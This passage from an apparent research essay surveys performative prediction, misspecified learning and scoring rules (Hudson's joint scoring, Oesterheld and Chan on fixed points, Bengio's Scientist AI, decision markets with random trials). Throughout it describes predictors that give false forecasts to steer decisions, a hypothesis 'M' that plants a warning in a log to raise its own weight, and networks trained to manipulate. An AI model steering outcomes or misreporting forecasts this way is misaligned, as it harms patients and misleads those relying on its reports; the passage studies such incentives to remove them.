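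The bank gives the hypotheses equal weight at first and sets its inflation target to the weighted average of their recommendations. In the simulation that Cho and Kasa show, the bank gains confidence in the second hypothesis for a while, then loses it permanently. The first hypothesis survives, and would lead towards inflation of 5% if the bank used it alone. The second hypothesis's recommendation is right, but the hypothesis leaves out the effect of unexpected inflation, so it doesn't fit the data perfectly. The first hypothesis captures the correlation that this effect produces between inflation and unemployment, but wrongly implies that the bank can exploit it.

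A more accurate hypothesis can change the result. Cho and Kasa report that in a similar model by Cogley and colleagues (2007), the central bank always learns the truth. In that model, the correct hypothesis includes expected inflation, and the bank already knows the parameter values in each hypothesis, so its policy depends only on the weight it gives each one.

The same goes for the share price. A hypothesis that included the pooled forecast's effect on the price would forecast better than both the others when prices were volatile. Because people test every forecast, Bayes' rule would shift weight to it. This differs greatly from the hospital, where T gained nothing on S under B. A predictor with a very large stock of hypotheses might well have one that accounts for the feedback. Cho and Kasa's theorem wouldn't apply then, because it covers one particular pair.

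Still, the theorem establishes that a hypothesis can lose because of the other hypotheses it competes with, even if it would learn the right answer when people used it alone. Demski's examples only suggest this.

Instead of pooling, Cho and Kasa propose using one hypothesis at a time, testing it against a fixed standard of accuracy, and replacing it only if it fails. While the bank uses the hypothesis that recommends zero inflation, the data rarely contradict it, so the bank almost never switches back. The constant hypothesis for share prices also does better, because it no longer has to forecast volatility that its rival creates. As the drift approaches zero, forecasters use it half the time instead of almost never. But in another of the central-bank examples, the method selects the wrong hypothesis.

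### Wrong hypotheses that guide decisions

In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) work out what can happen in the long run when two hypotheses, either or both of which may be wrong, compete to guide a choice between two actions. Their decision rule is Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis with probability equal to its weight and takes the action it recommends.

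In an invented example, a shop has two hypotheses about how many items it will sell at a price of $p$. The high-demand hypothesis predicts sales of $12 - p$, so if it is true, a price of 6 brings in the most money. The low-demand hypothesis predicts $8 - p$, so if it is true, the best price is 4. Under both hypotheses, raising the price by one loses one sale.

| | Sales at a price of 6 | Sales at a price of 4 |
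|---|---|---|
| High-demand hypothesis | 6 | 8 |
| Low-demand hypothesis | 2 | 4 |
| Truth, if raising the price by one loses 1.5 sales | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Truth, if raising the price by one loses 0.5 sales | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If customers are more sensitive to price than both hypotheses assume, the shop is in the same position as the seller who switched between two prices forever. At a price of 6, for instance, sales are 3.5, which is closer to the low-demand forecast. Dai and colleagues prove that the weights never settle in this case under Thompson sampling either.

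If customers are less sensitive to price than the hypotheses assume, sales at each price support the hypothesis that recommends it. One hypothesis eventually takes all the weight, and which one does depends partly on early luck. The shop may settle permanently on the low price, even though it would bring in 27 at the high price and only 22 at the low one. In the remaining case, one hypothesis forecasts better at both prices and always wins.

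In the hospital example with G and S, each treatment supports the hypothesis that recommends it. Thompson sampling makes it much harder for S to gain weight, because the hospital still gives A whenever it picks G. Each patient given A sets S back about 18 times as much as a patient given B helps it, so S would need a weight of about 95%, instead of 44%, for the odds to move towards it on average. If S reached that weight by luck, the hospital would rarely give A, and S could still win permanently.

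Dai and colleagues also argue that as the number of hypotheses grows, endless fluctuation among all of them becomes harder to sustain, so the weights are more likely to end up on one or a few.

### What it takes for a wrong model to last

Many people use one model at a time instead of averaging several. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies a person who does this and switches to a rival model only if the data are sufficiently more probable under the rival than under the current model, say 20 times more. Each model has adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the person starts with some degree of belief in each possible setting of them.

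Ba proves that a wrong model can last forever, even against the true one, if it meets two conditions. First, some settings of the model must give exactly the right forecasts for the actions they lead to, and a person who used only this model must have some chance of sticking to those actions. Second, the person's starting belief in those settings must be greater than one divided by the switching threshold, or 5% here. The model's forecasts can be wrong by any amount for actions the person doesn't take.

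Ville's inequality, which limited the chance that the hospital would ever try A, helps explain the second condition. Suppose the starting belief is 10%, and the person takes only actions that the model gets right. The model then assigns the data at least a tenth of their true probability. A rival can reach the threshold of 20 only by assigning the data at least twice their true probability, and the chance that this ever happens is at most a half.

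The condition can favour a simple wrong model over a correct one. People using a correct model with many parameters may spread their starting belief over so many settings that the right ones get too little weight. They may then abandon the model after some bad luck and get stuck with a wrong one. Ba applies the theory to effort at work and finds that overconfidence lasts in many cases where underconfidence corrects itself.

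In *Which misspecifications persist*, models become more common when the people who use them earn more, and this can eliminate a model that fits the data better. In one example, workers choose an effort level of 3, 4 or 5, with average payoffs of about 2.5, 2.8 and 2.6 after tax and the cost of effort. The tax rate jumps at an income just above 5, but the workers believe that tax is a fixed proportion of income, so they choose 5.

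Some workers then adopt a model that lets the tax rate rise with income and explains their tax bills better. But all their data come from incomes near the jump, so they conclude that the rate rises steeply everywhere and cut their effort to 3. They earn less than before, and the better-fitting model dies out.

The paper's rule that a new model must better explain the results of current actions depends on what counts as a new model. In the paper, people who adopt a new model add new possibilities to their old beliefs, so they may keep behaving as before. If a few hospitals instead replaced S with T and gave everyone treatment A, 70% of their patients would recover instead of 30%, and other hospitals would have good reason to copy them.

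People who use a wrong model can earn more than those who use the correct one, but only if others react to what they do. When one person faces a fixed environment, no belief can lead to a better action than the truth does. He and Libgober (2025), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, study games between pairs of people, such as two firms competing in the same market. For instance, a firm that misjudges demand may produce more, and its competitor may respond by producing less. They give conditions under which a wrong model can displace the correct one only if it leaves some question open, rather than fixing a single false belief, so that people who use it can draw different conclusions from different data.

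These criteria don't determine which explanation wins when several fit the data equally well. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that if parameters can vary continuously, Bayes' rule often breaks the tie by itself. It favours explanations that need fewer exact coincidences, and those that still fit almost as well when a coincidence is slightly off.

Jin's main example is a worker whose career is not advancing. One explanation is that the worker has no ability, in which case circumstances make no difference. The other is that the worker has ability but circumstances exactly cancel it. The data fit both explanations perfectly, but the first requires one number to take a precise value and the second requires two, so many more combinations of values come close to the first. After $n$ observations, the odds in favour of the first explanation have grown roughly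 in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, and the worker becomes certain of having no ability.

Acting on beliefs rules out some false ones that could otherwise survive for lack of testing. But it wouldn't help the hospital choose between S and T. To fit the records, each hypothesis only has to predict a 30% recovery rate under B, whatever it predicts for A.

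## Predictions that change the outcome directly

In the hospital that chose between treatments A and B, forecasts affected which treatment patients got but not how well it worked. In Cho and Kasa's share market, the forecast moved the price it was meant to predict. When a forecast changes the probability of the event it is about, this is called *performative prediction*. For example, a forecast of high inflation can make high inflation more likely if people respond by buying things before prices rise. A *fixed point* is a forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it.

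### A forecast of a drug shortage

Suppose a hospital pharmacy publishes the chance that it will run out of a drug next month. Some departments respond by stocking up, which makes a shortage more likely. The chance is 20% if no department stocks up and 70% if they all do, and the share that stock up equals the forecast. If the forecast is $p$, the true chance of a shortage is then

$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.$$

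The only fixed point is 40%. Now suppose the forecaster pays a penalty equal to the squared error, which is $(1-p)^2$ if the drug runs out and $p^2$ if it doesn't. This is a proper scoring rule, so honesty would be best if the departments ignored the forecast. Because they react, the expected penalty is

$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2 = 0.2 + 0.1p,$$

and the forecaster does best by announcing 0%. The penalty is the sum of two parts: $f(1-f)$, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and $(p-f)^2$, which measures how far off the forecast is.

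| Forecast | True chance | Unpredictability | Inaccuracy | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The forecaster loses 0.04 in accuracy by forecasting 0% instead of 40%, but gains 0.08 because the outcome becomes more predictable. This happens to benefit patients, because a shortage becomes less likely. If the chance of a shortage ran from 30% to 80% instead, the fixed point would be 60%, but the forecaster would score best by forecasting 100%. That false forecast would raise the chance of a shortage from 60% to 80%.

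The log score has the same problem in a milder form. A forecast of 0% is too risky because the penalty is infinite if the drug runs out. In the original example, the best forecast is about 18%, which makes the true chance 29%.

### What a better scoring rule can do

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for every proper scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty, there are cases with a single fixed point where some other forecast scores better. The paper also proves that if people's reactions are drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a fixed point is almost never the best forecast, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero.

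In the pharmacy example, if the forecaster moves from 40% to 39%, the true chance falls to 39.5%. The half-point error adds only 0.000025 to the penalty, because the error is squared. The outcome also becomes less unpredictable, which reduces the penalty by about 0.001, or 40 times as much. A small lie near a fixed point adds so little to the penalty that even a slight benefit is enough to outweigh it.

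When there are only two possible outcomes, a designer who knows an upper limit on how strongly the forecast can affect events can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that keeps the error very small must reward accuracy much more at some probabilities than at others. If the forecast has as much influence as in the drug example, their rule for keeping the error below about 0.7 percentage points makes accuracy near 67% roughly 360 times as important as accuracy near 50%. An AI system trained on such a rule might never learn to forecast well near 50%.

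With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. Some error remains under any proper scoring rule, and when the forecast has only a little influence, the error is at least proportional to that influence. The pharmacy would face this limit if it distinguished between a brief shortage and a long one.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five outcomes, with randomly generated reactions and a version of squared error as the score. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared differences between the forecast and the true probabilities. Across 948 runs, the average error was about 0.10 and the median was 0.076. A forecast that is 7 points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another has an error of about 0.10. The average distance from the honest fixed point was 0.15. These errors are large, but the simulated forecasts had a lot of influence, about as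 much on average as the pharmacy's, and most real forecasts probably have less.

Another remedy is to change how the forecaster learns. Suppose the pharmacy starts with a forecast of 0%, sees shortages 20% of the time, raises the forecast to 20%, sees shortages 30% of the time, and so on. The forecasts approach 40%. Each forecast is the best fit to the latest records, and the forecaster is never rewarded for how its next forecast affects shortages. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods of this kind end up at or near fixed points.

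A fixed point can still be bad. In their example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run, readers' reactions create fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Repeated updating moves any starting forecast below 60% to 10%, and any above 60% to 90%. Demski described a similar drift in the comments on John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019). Someone keeps asking a predictor what they will do, and tends to do whatever it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the predictor learns the regularities, and the two settle into a self-fulfilling pattern without either searching for one.

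### A fixed fee and an audit

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits, such as a court order that makes a financial institution hand over documents showing what it really believed. One of Chan's models has the same form as the drug example, with an original probability of 40% that drifts halfway towards the forecast. Suppose the forecaster's average fine from an audit is $k/2$ times the squared distance between the forecast and 40%. Under squared error, the forecaster does best by reporting $0.4 - 0.1/k$, as long as that isn't negative. This is 30% when $k$ is 1 and 39% when $k$ is 10, and no finite fine brings it to 40%. Chan proves that no finite fine is enough under any strictly proper scoring rule, unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

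Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee instead of paying for accuracy, while continuing the audits. The forecaster can then do better only by reducing the expected fine, so the best forecast is exactly 40%. But the chance of failing an audit has to depend on how far the forecast is from the right answer, so the auditor must already know a good deal about that answer. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

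The right answer in Chan's paper is the probability before anybody reacts to the forecast, which isn't always a fixed point. In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts push an event towards 50%, for example when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. If the original probability is 90%, the audit rewards a forecast of 90%, but publishing it lowers the true probability to about 64%.

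### A lone forecaster and a rival

As the expected-gain formula showed, a hypothesis competing for weight gains from outcomes that its rivals predict badly. This can push its forecast in the opposite direction from that of a forecaster scored alone, who gains from a more predictable world.

Suppose the pharmacy's predictor gives two hypotheses equal weights and publishes the pooled forecast. The first always forecasts 30%. If the second forecasts $p$, the pooled forecast is $0.15 + 0.5p$ and the true chance is $0.275 + 0.25p$. An honest forecast, one that matches the true chance, would be 36.7%. But the second hypothesis gains more log odds over the first, on average, by forecasting about 40%, which raises the true chance to 37.6%. The exaggeration helps because it moves the true chance further from the first hypothesis's 30%. A lone forecaster in the same hospital would announce 18%.

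The exaggeration is less than 3 points here, and it shrinks to about 0.3 points if the hypothesis has a tenth of the weight and all of its rivals forecast 30%. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly find that a prediction market settles close to a fixed point when each trader has little weight. A hypothesis that uses its forecast to influence people has to put its own accuracy at risk. M did not face this risk when it wrote in the diagnostic log, because nobody scored the log.

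### Scoring forecasts that nobody saw

Stuart Armstrong proposed a question-answering AI called a *counterfactual oracle*. On randomly chosen occasions, a machine hides the AI's forecast until the outcome is known, and only these hidden forecasts are scored. A forecast that nobody has read can't affect the outcome, so an ordinary proper scoring rule rewards honesty again.

The resulting forecast describes what would happen if no forecast were published. Suppose a tenth of the pharmacy's departments stock up when they see no forecast, so that the chance of a shortage is 25%. The best forecast is then 25%, and publishing it raises the true chance to 32.5%. The forecast would still help the pharmacy decide how much to order, but a department that took it literally would underestimate the risk.

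The method also requires that earlier forecasts people saw do not affect the hidden occasions, and that there are enough hidden occasions to learn from. If the predictor contains competing hypotheses, the hospital would also need to hide their log entries. Otherwise, M's warning in the log could still cause the ward to close, which would increase M's weight.

### Asking about each response

The pharmacy could instead ask for a separate forecast for each way the departments might respond. The chance of a shortage is 20% if nobody stocks up and 70% if everybody does, and publishing those two numbers doesn't change either of them. The pharmacy can also see from them that it should stop departments from stocking up, which it couldn't see from the single figure of 40%. Balcarcel and colleagues recommended this kind of forecast for ECMO.

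The list of responses has to be detailed enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. A forecaster could predict a poor meal at one of them, and the diner might then order something cheap there, which could make the prediction come true. Listing every dish solves this but makes the list long. Hudson shows that the diner can split the options in half, ask which half leads to the better result, and repeat, so about ten comparisons are enough for a thousand options.

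Forecasting the outcome of each possible response separately also lets forecasters steer decisions again. In another of Hudson's examples, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can match the death rate it leads to, because a forecast of 70% or less leads to a death rate of 90% and a higher one leads to a death rate of 20%. If the unit keeps retraining its model, the forecasts swing back and forth. A forecaster that maximises its own accuracy predicts exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the extra care.

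If the unit asks for both forecasts, the forecaster's best strategy is to say truthfully that 90% will die without extra care and falsely that even more will die with it. The unit then withholds the care, so nobody tests the false forecast, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.09 instead of 0.16. Hudson's paper is mainly about removing this incentive.

### Scoring two forecasters against each other

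Hudson's solution is to ask two or more predictors and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. These adjusted scores always add up to zero. If the hospital chooses an action with more predictable results, every predictor's original score improves by the same amount, and the gains cancel in the subtraction.

Suppose two predictors advise the intensive care unit, both know the true death rates, and the unit believes the lower of their two forecasts for each option. If both falsely say that 95% will die with extra care, the unit withholds it and each scores zero. The joint lie can't last, because if one predictor instead gave the true rate of 20%, the unit would provide extra care and the honest predictor would beat the other by $(0.95 - 0.2)^2$, or about 0.56. If both are honest, neither gains by changing its forecast, since the unit would still believe the other's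 20%.

Hudson proves this for any number of actions and outcomes, assuming that at least two predictors know the true probabilities and that the decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives it. In every equilibrium (where no predictor can do better by changing only its own forecasts), the decision-maker takes the action it would have chosen with full information, and every predictor is honest about that action. Predictors have no reason to lie about the other actions, but no strict reason to be accurate about them either. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

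Averaging the forecasts also works when there are two predictors, for most ordinary kinds of preferences. With three or more it can fail, because they might all understate how good the best action is, and no single predictor could raise the average enough for that action to be chosen. A Bayesian predictor averages the forecasts of thousands of hypotheses, so it can fail in this way.

The same scoring improves forecasts that people react to directly. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson's longer account of the work, describes a version in which one predictor publishes its forecast and the other sees it before answering privately. In the pharmacy example, the private answer will be the true chance, $0.2 + 0.5p$, so the first predictor loses by $(p - 0.2 - 0.5p)^2$. It avoids a loss only by forecasting 40%. If there are several fixed points, as in the bank-run example, the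 scoring favors none of them, so it removes any reward for causing a bank run but doesn't reward preventing one.

Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the networks learn how their forecasts affected decisions. Networks scored alone became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but after early progress they became less accurate across all actions, and the decisions stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and decisions kept improving.

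In another test, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. The most effective treatment was to randomly switch off parts of a single network to produce two slightly different forecasts, then score them against each other. This reduced manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it.

A decision-maker may also ask about the wrong outcomes. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a manager choosing whether to keep an old software system or install a new one. If the forecasts distinguish minor failures from major ones, the old system has the higher expected value (7.6 versus 7.45). If the forecasts group all failures together and the manager assumes the two kinds are equally likely, the new system looks better (about 7.8 versus 7.1).

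Their remedy is to have one AI model group the outcomes, then reward a second model and penalise the first if splitting a group changes the decision. They tried this on images of handwritten digits, where a model chose which pixels to show a judge. It learned to reveal about 35 of the 784 pixels, and the judge still recognised the digit more than 98.5% of the time. The same model played all the experts in their experiments, so the experts always had the same information.

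### Why rivalry helps in one case and hurts in the other

Demski describes how competition leads hypotheses to manipulate events, whereas Hudson uses competition to prevent manipulation. The two kinds of competition are similar, though. S gained even though Bayes' rule already scored G and S in the way Hudson recommends, since it changes the log odds between two hypotheses by the difference in their log scores.

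The difference is that Hudson's theorem assumes all the predictors have the true probabilities, so no action can give one of them an advantage over an honest opponent. S had an advantage under treatment B because G was wrong about that treatment.

The incentive returns if the intensive care unit averages the forecasts of two predictors, only one of which is informed. Suppose the informed predictor knows that 20% of patients will die with extra care and 90% without it, while the other always says 50%. If the informed predictor is honest, the averages are 35% with extra care and 70% without. The unit provides the care, and the informed predictor wins by $(0.5 - 0.2)^2 = 0.09$. If it falsely says that 99% will die with extra care, that average rises to 74.5%, the unit withholds the care, and the informed predictor wins by $(0.5 - 0.9)^2 = 0.16$. The scores still add up to zero, but the informed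 predictor scores higher by lying, and more patients die as a result.

Hudson acknowledges this limit in *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*. After a long search for a rule that would work when predictors have private information, Hudson came to doubt that one exists. One difficulty is that the choice of an action reveals something about what the other predictors said. A predictor should therefore report what it would believe if it learned that the action had been chosen, which may differ from what it believes now. Hudson conjectures that predictors who keep announcing forecasts in public would come to agree, but they might also mislead each other early on to gain later.

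In the comments on that post, one reader asks whether zero-sum scoring also stops predictors from making the world *less* predictable, which is Demski's worry. Hudson answers that it does, because disorder hurts all the predictors equally. This is true if they all predict the disorder. Another reader imagines a predictor that bribes a presidential candidate, Bob, to drop out and then bets on Alice. Hudson agrees that this would benefit the predictor, but replies that a predictive model can normally only make predictions. M is in the same position as the predictor that bribes Bob, because it has a way to act and has information about its actions that its rivals lack.

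One way to give rivals the same information is to use two copies of one model. Each copy then has to treat the other's forecast as fixed, even though the two forecasts will always match, and Hudson says nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model reasons this way. A commenter suggested doing the same for logical induction by giving every trader a twin with the same information and making the pair's earnings add up to zero. The traders already compete for limited money, but against others with different information. Even with twins, the prices for actions the agent never takes could stay wrong.

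Twins would not help a Bayesian predictor choose between its hypotheses, because the odds between two identical hypotheses never change. The predictor learns by comparing hypotheses that disagree, and that disagreement also lets a hypothesis gain by steering the outcome. Joint scoring therefore seems better suited to training a model than to weighting the hypotheses inside one.

### Forecasters who can act on the outcome

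Some forecasters can affect the outcome they are predicting. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) give the example of a company that runs a prediction market on whether a product will launch on time, which gives its employees an incentive to sabotage the launch. They propose principal-aligned scoring rules, which are meant to remove such incentives.

A simple rule of this kind would work in the pharmacy. Suppose a forecaster announces a 100% chance of a shortage. Under squared error, the penalty is 0 if the drug runs out and 1 if it doesn't, so the forecaster has a reason to hide some of the stock. If the pharmacy adds a bonus of 1 whenever there is no shortage, the forecaster gets the same total either way. After any lower forecast, the forecaster is better off without a shortage. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so the rule is still proper.

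Shi and colleagues prove that with $n$ forecasters, this kind of safety can in the worst case cost about $n$ times as much as an ordinary scheme. In the pharmacy, each person who could hide the drug would need a separate bonus. The approach also assumes that whoever designs the rule can tell which outcomes are worse. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) notes that the person paying in this setting only observes what happens and doesn't choose between actions.

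The bonus doesn't make forecasts honest when people react to them. In the version of the pharmacy example where the chance of a shortage ran from 30% to 80%, the bonus changes the best forecast from 100% to 0%. The 0% forecast is still false, although it makes a shortage less likely. The bonus also wouldn't stop M, because every hypothesis gets the same bonus when the ward stays open, so their relative weights don't change.

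### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to avoid this incentive by changing how a predictor learns. They proposed the Scientist AI in 2025 and set out a formal safety argument for it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). LawZero, the organisation developing the system, illustrates the incentive in *The Case for Scientist AI* with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup. The player could make an accurate forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game.

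The main requirement is *consequence-invariance*, which means that no part of training may reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor because of what happens after people use its answers. The predictor trains on a fixed set of data, and developers may not choose between saved versions based on which was more accurate after release. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers.

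Bengio and colleagues deal with performative prediction by treating the published forecast as set from outside the predictor. The pharmacy would ask how likely a shortage is under each forecast it might publish. The chance is 25% if it publishes 10%, and 40% if it publishes 40%. A separate program then decides which forecast to publish, using written criteria that people can inspect. In the bank-run example, it could choose the fixed point at 10% over the one at 90% because a bank run is bad. Making this choice openly, outside the predictor, seems a real improvement on leaving it to a scoring rule or the starting forecast.

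When there is no fixed point, the program can publish the forecast closest to one. In Hudson's intensive care unit example, that forecast is 70%, which misses the true figure by 20 points, while any forecast that triggered extra care would miss by more than 50. The program would therefore publish 70%, and patients would not get the extra care. The design includes a separate check for harmful answers that might catch this, but closeness to a fixed point is not a safe criterion by itself.

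The safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of randomly initialised predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and the training doesn't push predictors towards them. They haven't measured either number for a real system. Hudson, writing earlier about predictors without goals in general, thought the idea fine in principle but knew of no way to build one, since a process that selects for good behaviour may also select for agents that imitate it.

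The theorem also measures safety against the pooled forecast that exact Bayesian inference would give, and that forecast can be wrong. If a hospital's records contain only patients who received treatment B, the pooled forecast for treatment A may be as pessimistic as S's, and a predictor that reproduced it perfectly would still keep patients away from A.

Consequence-invariance applies to one round of training at a time. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add records of what happened after release to the next round's training data. If a forecast has changed what departments buy or which patients get treatment, those changes will be in the new records, and hypotheses that fit them will gain weight. Labelling the records with the forecasts people had seen would help the next predictor detect the influence, but it would not supply the outcomes of treatments that nobody gave.

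## Decision and scoring rules that remove the reward for steering

Hudson's zero-sum scoring lets a decision-maker pick the action that looks best every time, but it relies on at least two forecasters who know the true probabilities. The hypotheses in a predictor usually have different information. Another approach changes how the decision-maker chooses actions and scores forecasts, so that a forecaster gets the same average score whichever action the decision-maker favours.

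### Why always choosing the best forecast invites lies

In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed the obvious decision rule of taking the action with the best forecast, which they called *max*. As Hudson explains, they proved that under max, no scoring rule that treats all actions and outcomes alike gives a lone forecaster the right incentives.

For example, suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 10%. B's results are much easier to forecast because B usually fails. Under squared error, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.24 if the hospital gives A and 0.09 if it gives B. The forecaster can therefore expect a lower penalty by claiming that A cures only 5%, so that the hospital gives B.

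A bonus for good outcomes can remove a single forecaster's reward for steering the decision. It doesn't work in a market that pays each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast, because the bonus is part of both scores and cancels out. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* credits Othman and Sandholm with showing that no scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy in such a market if the decision maker always chooses the action with the best forecast.

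In an example from *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), a company will invest in whichever of solar and wind energy seems more likely to make a profit. The market puts the probability of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last forecaster to report knows that the probability for solar is really 1/3 and agrees with the market about wind.

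If the forecaster is honest, the company chooses wind. Nobody finds out how solar would have done, so the forecaster earns nothing for correcting the solar prediction. If the forecaster corrects solar and also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, and the forecaster earns 2/9 of a point on average under a version of squared error. The same opportunity exists under any proper scoring rule.

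### Dividing by the chance of the action

In Chen and colleagues' remedy, the decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, a property called *full support*. It then divides each score by the probability it had given to the action it took.

Let $d_a$ be the probability of taking action $a$, $q_a(o)$ the probability of outcome $o$ under that action, and $s(p_a, o)$ the ordinary score for forecasting $p_a$ when $o$ happens. The expected score is

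$$\sum_a d_a \sum_o q_a(o)\, \frac{s(p_a, o)}{d_a} = \sum_a \sum_o q_a(o)\, s(p_a, o).$$

The $d_a$ outside the inner sum cancels the one in the denominator. If the decision-maker takes an action one time in a hundred, the rule multiplies the score for that action's forecast by a hundred when the action is taken, so on average every forecast gets full weight. The forecaster's expected score is the same as if each action had its own prediction market and every market paid out. Changing the decision doesn't change that expected score, so the forecaster gains nothing by lying to influence the decision.

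The table applies this to the forecaster in the energy example, assuming the company picks the energy source with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other source 10% of the time.

| Expected score | Honest forecast | False claim that wind can't make a profit |
|---|---|---|
| Company always picks the higher forecast | 0 | 0.22 |
| Company picks it 90% of the time, ordinary scores | 0.02 | 0.17 |
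| Company picks it 90% of the time, divided scores | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Random choice on its own barely reduces the reward for lying. It exposes the false forecast for wind only one time in ten, and the lie makes the profitable test of solar nine times as likely. The division removes both advantages.

A scoring rule can strictly reward honesty only if every action has some chance of being chosen, a condition called full support. Suppose the decision-maker will never give treatment A, and two forecasters disagree only about A. One believes it cures 5% of patients and the other believes it cures 70%. Any given report earns both the same expected score, because A's results never affect the score. No rule can therefore make "5%" the better report for one and "70%" the better report for the other, as strictly rewarding honesty would require. Chen and colleagues prove that full support is both necessary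 and sufficient for such a rule to exist, and that under any smooth rule of this kind, payments must vary inversely with the probability of the action.

Wang and Pfeiffer's *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that forecasters don't have to know the actions' probabilities in advance, as long as they trust that none will be zero. It also shows how to run the scheme with tickets, which many traders find more familiar than scores. A winning ticket pays one dollar divided by the probability of the action, so it pays $100 if that probability was 1%.

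The incentive for honesty applies to each forecast taken by itself. Someone who forecasts several times might still mislead other forecasters early on and profit by correcting them later. The hypotheses in the hospital examples can't be misled because they are fixed numbers, but strategic hypotheses could have this problem.

### Random trials in the hospital

In the three-hypothesis version of the hospital example, a run of failures under treatment B can leave G with almost no weight and S ahead of T by 6 to 1. The pooled forecast is then 14% for A and 30% for B, so the hospital gives B. Because S and T agree about B, T never catches up.

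Now suppose the hospital gives A to a random 1% of patients. A cures 70% of them, so the first success under A comes after about 143 patients on average. That success multiplies T's odds against S by 14, because T predicted a 70% cure rate for A and S predicted 5%. If A has had no failures before then, the odds shift from 6 to 1 against T to more than 2 to 1 in its favor, and the hospital switches to A. Each earlier failure divides T's odds by about 3.2, but there is a 91% chance that the first success is enough to change the decision.

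T benefits because it is already in the pool. If the predictor contains only G and S, with equal weights, S still gains from its false forecast for A, even though the same trials now test that forecast. When 1% of patients get A, the log odds move towards S by an average of 0.066 per patient, whereas S would lose 1.50 per patient if the hospital chose A every time.

With divided scores, S loses an average of 1.42 per patient whichever treatment the hospital favours. S would have the same average loss if the hospital could see how every patient would have done under both treatments.

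Using this in Bayes' rule is awkward, though. Weights depend on running totals of log scores, so multiplying a score by 100 raises the ratio of two forecasts to the hundredth power. One recovery under A would multiply T's odds against S by $14^{100}$, a number with 115 digits, and one failure would divide them by about $10^{50}$. The scores are right on average, but the predictor would swing from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in another.

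A gentler version gives each random trial of A its full weight and each result under B about 1/99 of its usual weight. S then loses 0.014 per patient on average, again regardless of which treatment the hospital favours. Honest predictions are still rewarded, but the predictor misses most of what it could have learned from the patients who received B, and it learns a hundred times more slowly than if it could see both results.

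### What the random choices cost

Sometimes the unpopular action is worse. If S had been right that A cures only 5%, about one fewer patient in every 400 would recover under the 1% rule, for as long as the hospital kept using it.

The decision-maker must also be willing to act on the lottery's result. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who must sometimes hire the slower of two developers, and concede that this is "simply not credible behavior". If the manager will ignore the lottery, the decision rule lacks full support, and forecasters who suspect this again have a reason to lie.

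As the probability of the bad choice approaches zero, the amount a decision-maker might have to pay grows without limit, so Chen and colleagues suggest starting from the budget. Suppose the most that a market could owe for either of two actions is $1,000 before dividing by the action's probability, and the company can afford to lose $50,000. Each action then needs at least a 2% chance, so the company can take its favourite up to 98% of the time.

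Some actions are too dangerous to take with even a tiny probability. A hospital shouldn't randomly give a drug that one credible hypothesis predicts will kill the patient. Repetition adds to the risk, since an action with a 1% chance each time will almost certainly happen at least once in a thousand decisions. Testing is most needed when one hypothesis predicts that an action will cause a disaster and the others disagree, but those actions are often unsafe to test. Full support doesn't help distinguish a false warning from a true one in advance.

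In *Decision Selection Bias*, Robin Hanson suggests a lottery that cancels planned changes at random, arguing that this costs much less than imposing changes the market has rejected. Such a lottery would show what happens without the policies the market favors. But it would never test a policy that a false forecast had kept out, which is the case that matters for S.

*futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, which introduced the bronze bull example, is more pessimistic. It argues that randomisation makes the market ineffective for decisions, fails to fix the problem, or lets wealthy people use the market to buy influence. The first complaint seems too strong for a hospital that treats thousands of similar patients, where randomising 1% of cases can supply useful evidence. It is much more persuasive for a government that makes a decision once.

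### Bandit algorithms and a market in policies

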